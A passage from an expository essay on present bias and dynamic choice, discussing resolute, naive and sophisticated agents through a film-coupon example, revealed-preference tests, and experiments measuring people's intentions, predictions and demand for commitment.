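For the same reason, the cost version provides no argument for resolute choice. McClennen answers the objection pragmatically, arguing that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones and that the later self, too, can gain from belonging to a person who keeps to her plans. Here both agents write the report at date 2, so being resolute gains nothing. They would act differently only if an accident kept them from writing it then. At date 3 the resolute agent would write the report, at a cost of 8, while the sophisticated one would wait another week, at a cost of 13.

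The reply has more force in the reward version. A resolute agent saves the coupon for the last film, worth 13, while a sophisticated agent uses it at once on the mediocre film, worth 3. Self 1 values these outcomes at 6.5 and 3, so a sophisticated self 1 would pay up to 3.5 for a device that locked the coupon away. A resolute agent gets the same result without the device. Self 3 also does better by her own standards if the agent is resolute, because she still has the last film to look forward to, worth 6.5 to her, whereas a sophisticated agent's self 3 has no coupon left.

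But this compares two kinds of person, and at date 3 self 3 already has the coupon. She can use it now for 8 or save it for 6.5. She has already benefited from her earlier selves' trust, just as you already have the million dollars when the time comes to drink the toxin. McClennen's argument shows that an agent would do well to make herself resolute if she could. Whether it also gives self 3 a reason to save the coupon depends on whether she should judge actions one at a time or judge the whole way of choosing that produced them. The argument can't settle that, because it assumes that the whole way of choosing should be judged by its results.

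Bratman later suggested a test that would separate the two cases. Roughly, a person has reason to stick to a plan if she would later be glad she had and would regret having given in. The test supports saving the coupon, because on the last Saturday she will be glad to see a film worth 13 instead of remembering one worth 8. It does not require her to drink the toxin, since she would then be ill and wish she had not. However, the test gives weight to how self 4 will see things, and self 3 may ask why that should count for more than her own view.

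Van Hees and Roy suggest that intentions can have the more modest role of breaking ties between plans with the same expected value. In the earlier version of the coupon problem where self 3 was indifferent, following the plan to save the coupon would break the tie the way her earlier selves prefer, without making her worse off.

If the agent is resolute and knows it, her later selves do what self 1 wanted, and self 1 expects them to. Along the path she follows, i_1, b_1 and σ agree even though her tastes change. Self 1's plan is then an intention on both Bratman's and Velleman's accounts, and her forecast is correct because she will keep to the plan. In the cost version she would still behave the same way as a sophisticated agent, so experimenters who want to classify subjects as resolute need a task more like the coupon, where the two types act differently.

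## What choices and experiments reveal about intentions and beliefs

An observer sees the action a person takes at each history she reaches. He can't see what she intended or expected, or what she would have done at the histories she avoided. Suppose a woman in the cost version of the film example writes her report on the last Saturday. She may be naive, with β = 1/2, or she may have no present bias and have liked the earlier films better. The observer can't tell which unless he knows how much she valued each film.

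More detailed data on a single decision problem may not help. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, a naive spender, a sophisticated spender and a person whose preferences never change all consume the same amounts. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, mentions a more general result by Blow and co-authors, that consumption and saving alone cannot distinguish a naive present-biased person from one whose preferences never change.

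Researchers have therefore compared the same person's choices across several problems, asked people what they want and what they expect, and offered them ways to restrict their later choices.

### Choices from more than one menu

In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023), Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid work out what an observer can learn from people's actions alone when he sees them in several problems. The diner who chooses a restaurant and then a meal can illustrate their two-period examples. Suppose restaurants A and B both serve pasta and fish every day. On Monday A also serves a third dish, and on Tuesday B serves it instead. The observer sees where the diner goes and what she orders, but not what she planned to order on the way there. He assumes that each self has the same tastes on both days and is never indifferent.

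| Monday (A has the third dish) | Tuesday (B has the third dish) | Could she be naive? | Could she be sophisticated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to B, orders fish | Goes to A, orders fish | No | Yes |
| Goes to A, orders pasta | Goes to B, orders fish | Yes | No |

In the first row, she avoids the restaurant with the longer menu both times. A naive diner would expect to order her favourite available meal. By going to B on Monday, she would show that she prefers some meal at B, either pasta or fish, to everything at A. By going to A on Tuesday, she would show the opposite. A sophisticated diner could have a simple reason for both choices. Perhaps the third dish is a burger, and she knows she would order it if she saw it.

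In the second row, she goes to the restaurant with the third dish both times and orders something else. A naive diner might do this if the third dish is a salad that she intends to order until she sits down. But a sophisticated diner would know on Tuesday that she would order pasta at A, because she ordered it there on Monday from a longer menu. Going to B would therefore show that she prefers fish at B to pasta at A. By the same reasoning, she would have known on Monday that she would order fish at B, so going to A for pasta would show the opposite preference.

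Neither row fits a diner with a single, unchanging ranking of meals. If her choices did fit such a ranking, they would also fit both models, since the models allow the two selves to agree. The observer can therefore rule out naivety or sophistication, but he can't show that someone who behaves consistently has selves that disagree.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid generalise both arguments. If her first choice differs in every observation, the data fit the naive model exactly when, in every group of observations, the options she chose between after her first choices include at least one that was not among those she passed up. The data fit the sophisticated model exactly when the preferences they reveal contain no cycle. Here, choosing an outcome reveals a preference for it over an earlier one if she could have repeated the earlier first choice and then faced a menu that included her earlier second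 choice and no new options. Both tests also work for more than two periods. However, the proof for the sophisticated model gives every self after the first the same preferences, so such data can't show whether the later selves disagree.

Surveys usually record only one consumption path per person. In 2021, Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed a test of the sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic model for such data. It uses the model's first-order conditions, which are meant to ensure that no small change in spending would bring a gain. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the test is too lenient. If prices fall over time and fall proportionally more at first, every consumption path passes. They also give a path that passes even though it is a local minimum for self 1 under the preferences that the test recovers, so almost any small change would make her better off. It passes because first-order conditions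 hold at minima as well as maxima.

Freeman's method uses the timing of a single task and works well with the film coupon. Let β be 1/2, and suppose the coupon is valid only on certain dates and the person must use it on one of them.

| Dates on which the coupon is valid | Naive person uses it at | Sophisticated person uses it at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Date 1 | Date 1 |
| 1 and 3 | Date 3 | Date 3 |
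| 1, 2 and 3 | Date 2 | Date 1 |

Naive and sophisticated agents behave alike when there are two dates, but not when there are three. A naive self 1 waits for the great film, which is worth 8/2 = 4 to her, but self 2 prefers 5 immediately. A sophisticated self 1 foresees this and takes 3 now, because waiting is worth only 5/2 = 2.5 to her.

Adding date 3 to the first row makes the naive person use the coupon later, and adding date 2 to the second row makes the sophisticated person use it earlier, although neither uses it on the added date. Freeman treats the first kind of change as a hallmark of naivety and the second as a hallmark of sophistication, without assuming any particular form of discounting. With more dates, the comparison needs more care, because an added date can also make a sophisticated person act later. In the cost version, extending the deadline from date 3 to date 4 moves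 the sophisticated writer from date 1 to date 2.

A person's route can also be evidence of what she intended. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* presents an early attempt to use such evidence, a program that infers preferences while allowing for both naive and sophisticated agents. If someone heads for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, the program infers that she is either naive or choosing largely at random. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, since otherwise she would not have set out for it. In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program still assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, because a dynamically inconsistent person may choose one restaurant more often even if the other is worth more to her overall. A model without dynamic inconsistency infers that she prefers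 doughnuts and must treat one of the three episodes as noise.

### Ideal, predicted and actual choices

Asking people is the most direct way to find out what they intend and expect. *Sophistication about Self-Control* (Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues, 2021) uses a nationally representative German survey to compare people's ideal weight with the weight they predicted and the weight they later had. It classifies people who reached their ideal as time-consistent, those who expected to reach it but did not as naive, and those who correctly expected to miss it as sophisticated.

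About a third of the population was time-consistent. Slightly more than half of the others were at least partly aware of their self-control problems, and the rest were completely naive. The aware group had higher IQs and better-educated parents than the naive group, and was more likely to take up commitment devices.

Ideal weight is a doubtful measure of intention. In the formal theory, i_h is what a self would impose on her later selves after taking the drawbacks into account. Someone may think 70 kilograms ideal but not worth a year of dieting, and if she weighs 80 and expects to stay there, she has no conflict with her later selves. The survey would still classify her as sophisticated. Predictions are also unreliable if people state a goal when asked for a forecast. Someone may say "75" because she has resolved to reach that weight, but expect 78.

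Experiments with paid work avoid some of these problems because participants have to do the work they choose. Suppose a worker earns a wage w for each task and receives the money later. The disutility of one more task, measured in money, is proportional to the number she has already done. Let δ be 1. When she decides today how much to work next week, both the effort and the pay are in the future, so β cancels out. She chooses the number at which the disutility of the last task equals w, say 40. Next week, the effort is immediate but the pay is still in the future, so she stops when the disutility of the last task equals βw. If β is 0.8, she does 32 tasks. If she had expected her present bias to be β̂ = 0.9, she would have predicted 36.

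The three numbers are her intention (40), her belief (36) and her action (32). She foresaw half of the difference between what she wanted and what she did, so she understood half of her present bias:

(1 − β̂)/(1 − β) = 0.1/0.2 = 1/2.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, collected all three kinds of number from 100 participants over seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted some of their later choices. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave an estimated β of 0.83. (The drop is smaller than in the example because it also depends on how quickly extra tasks become more burdensome.) Their predictions showed little awareness of this bias. According to the abstract on Rabin's website, they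 understood 9–18% of it, which corresponds to a β̂ of about 0.97 to 0.98.

### Do recent measurements agree?

A three-day online experiment published in 2026 by Cerrone and her co-authors found much more awareness. Participants chose how much transcription work to do at five wages, and each additional job required more typing than the one before. They received all their pay on the third day, so the work and the money could each be immediate or delayed. Of 138 people who started, 108 finished with complete data. The researchers then dropped people whose choices never varied and those who most often broke basic rules, such as the rule that people should work more for a higher wage, which left 80 for the main analysis.

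These participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one and predicted a difference of 10%. The table compares these results with those of earlier experiments, using the ranges that Cerrone and her co-authors report. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) measured only β. Fedyk (2024) followed Augenblick and Rabin's method and also asked participants about each other.

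| Experiment | Estimated β for work | Estimated β̂ for work |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.89 | Not measured |
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 |
| Cerrone and co-authors | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |

All four experiments found present bias about work, but their results differ on how well people foresee it. In the first two that measured β̂, people predicted their own behaviour as if they had no bias. In the latest one, they anticipated somewhat more than half of their bias. Fedyk's participants estimated other people's β at 0.87, close to the true figure, so they understood present bias in general but did not apply it to themselves.

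The 2026 result is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between actual and predicted bias is not statistically significant, so the data don't rule out full sophistication. A simple regression rules out complete naivety, since participants predicted a significant drop in work. But the structural estimates that allow for different biases about work and money don't, because their confidence intervals for β̂ include 1.

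Cerrone and her co-authors suggest that their participants made better predictions because they looked only a day or two ahead, whereas earlier experiments had a week between sessions. Their participants also did the day's work between making choices and making predictions, so they were less likely to repeat the number they had just given. Another difference is that the two earlier experiments always paid later and had to assume that people are equally biased about work and money. That assumption is doubtful, since Augenblick and colleagues found very little inconsistency in choices about money, and the 2026 estimates for money are indistinguishable from 1. But it can't easily explain the disagreement about awareness, because imposing it on the 2026 data gave a β of 0.71 and a β̂ of 0.74, which made people look more sophisticated.

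Results may also depend on whether a participant's choice is sure to be carried out. Participants usually make many choices, and the experimenter carries out one at random, so any of them could count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days in advance or just before starting. Their present bias was far greater when their choice was certain to take effect. If this result holds up, most experiments have underestimated present bias. They may also have mismeasured people's awareness of it, because someone who correctly predicts her choice when it might not be carried out may not know what she would choose if the work were certain.

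Asking people to predict their behaviour can also change it. Freeman notes that someone may later try to match her prediction, either for a reward or because she likes to be consistent. A large reward for accuracy would let a sophisticated person commit herself to working hard by predicting that she will, but a small reward gives her little reason to think carefully. Cerrone and her co-authors chose a small reward, paying 20 pence if a randomly selected prediction was within two jobs of the actual choice. About 87% of predictions were that close.

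A sincere, careful prediction can be wrong for reasons unrelated to present bias. If a worker expects a quiet week and gets a busy one, she will do less than she predicted. Her belief b_h was wrong, but she may have understood her preferences perfectly.

### Commitment and flexibility

A sophisticated person may pay to bind her later selves, while a naive person sees no need to. Economists have therefore treated demand for commitment as evidence of sophistication. Freeman mentions two field studies in which only 28% and 35% of people accepted free commitment devices, but these low rates may not mean that most people are naive.

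But a sophisticated person may refuse commitment because she wants to stay flexible. In the cost version of the film example, a sophisticated self 2 would accept a free device that forced self 3 to write the report, because it would cut her cost from 5 to 4. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that she will be ill on the third Saturday, and that writing would then cost her 30. To self 2, the expected cost of using the device is

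0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.1.

She would refuse the device and write the report now, although she predicts her later behaviour perfectly. People without present bias would have no use for it either.

Demand for commitment can even fall as people become more sophisticated, as it did in an experiment by Carrera and others that Cerrone and her co-authors cite. Ericson and Laibson (2018) also warn in *Intertemporal Choice* that people can give special weight to the present without wanting commitment. Researchers can therefore infer little about someone's beliefs from her refusal of a commitment device unless they know what she would have done without it.

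Le Yaouanq (2015) makes that comparison in *Anticipating preference reversals*. A person first chooses between menus, and the researcher later observes what she picks from them. (David Ahn, Ryota Iijima and Todd Sarver independently developed a similar approach, and the four later published together.) Suppose a menu contains a healthy and an unhealthy meal. The person would like her later self to eat the healthy one, and she later chooses it 60% of the time. The researcher offers to replace the menu with a lottery that gives her the healthy meal with probability κ and the unhealthy one otherwise.

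If she predicts her behaviour correctly, she accepts the lottery whenever κ is above 0.6. If she thinks she will choose the healthy meal 90% of the time, she refuses a lottery with κ = 0.75, even though it would give her the healthy meal more often than she will choose it. Her belief can be inferred from the κ at which she is indifferent, here 0.9, and the difference of 0.3 between this and the actual frequency of 0.6 measures her naivety. This method doesn't assume a particular form of discounting or require asking her what she will do.

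The method assumes that she knows what she will want her later self to eat. If she thinks the unhealthy meal might be the better choice, she will value the menu for its flexibility and may look naive. Le Yaouanq also considers people who find it unpleasant to resist temptation. They may accept a lottery that looks too unfavourable because it spares them the struggle, so they can look pessimistic about their behaviour but not naive.

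To avoid uncertainty about what people want, Le Yaouanq tested the method on memory. Participants could win money on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, he compared this with a lottery for the same prize that didn't require logging in, and found the probability of winning, κ, at which they liked both options equally. Someone whose κ was 0.8 and who logged in on six of the ten days overestimated her memory by 0.2. He classified 56% of participants as naive, 29% as sophisticated and 15% as pessimistic, and most were partly aware that they would forget.

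Logging in takes some effort, which would make the lottery more attractive and so make people seem less naive than they are. But ten days give only a rough idea of how often someone remembers, so some people may have been put in the wrong group by chance. Le Yaouanq acknowledges that forgetting is psychologically different from giving in to temptation. The experiment shows that people can be too optimistic about their future behaviour, but not that they underestimate present bias.

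### Naive, resolute or sophisticated

If someone carries out her original plan, an observer may not know whether her preferences stayed the same or she was resolute and kept to the plan after they changed. Naive and resolute people also value a decision problem the same way at the start, since both expect to carry out the best plan. A sophisticated person who cannot bind herself may value it less. Knowing both what people do and how they valued the problem beforehand therefore helps to tell these cases apart.

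Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, collected both decisions and valuations. Most of their subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. In Hey and Panaccione's *Dynamic decision making* (2011), subjects made two decisions about how to allocate a sum of money, with a random event in between. Most of these subjects were instead resolute, some were sophisticated, and few were naive or "myopic" (a separate category).

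Many people are resolute in both studies, which is a problem for models that allow only naive and sophisticated agents. The studies differ in how common naivety is. This may be partly because the types are ways of handling a particular problem rather than fixed traits, so someone could be resolute when dividing a sum of money and naive in a more complicated decision. We can't learn much about present bias from either result, because keeping to a plan for allocating money is a different challenge from keeping to a diet.

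*Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* extends this classification to choices where people don't know the odds. It first tests whether participants update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and rejects this hypothesis for more than half of them. It then examines whether those who depart from the standard theory do so as part of a conscious plan, and classifies them as resolute, naive or sophisticated.

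### Keeping a diary of intentions and beliefs

In 2015 Méder suggested that researchers and therapists who deal with procrastination or impulsivity should pay attention to the gap between intentions and beliefs. An addict, for example, could keep a diary of how he wants to behave and how he thinks he will behave.

In the cost version, a sophisticated self 2 who had not written the report would record that she wants to write it next Saturday but expects to go to the film. A naive self 2 would record that she both wants and expects to write it. A week later, the diary would show that neither had written it. A therapist might offer the sophisticated woman a way to bind herself, but the naive woman would have little interest in that until she had compared a few of her old forecasts with what she did.

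Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a diary. The work experiments come closest, since participants both chose and predicted their later work, but these experiments were designed to measure awareness rather than improve behaviour. Keeping a diary would probably also change the behaviour it records, because people may feel worse about breaking an intention they have written down. This effect would be a problem in research, though it might be welcome in therapy.

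More accurate beliefs could still do harm. Cobb-Clark and colleagues found that sophistication generally goes with better health and wellbeing, and that it fully makes up for limited self-control when people face immediate costs for later benefits. The theory predicts that foresight helps in such cases because it discourages delay. But resisting a temptation is more like saving the film coupon, where the sophisticated agent gives in first. An addict who learns from his diary to expect a relapse next week may see less point in abstaining today, so a trial would need to measure what people do as well as how accurately they predict it.
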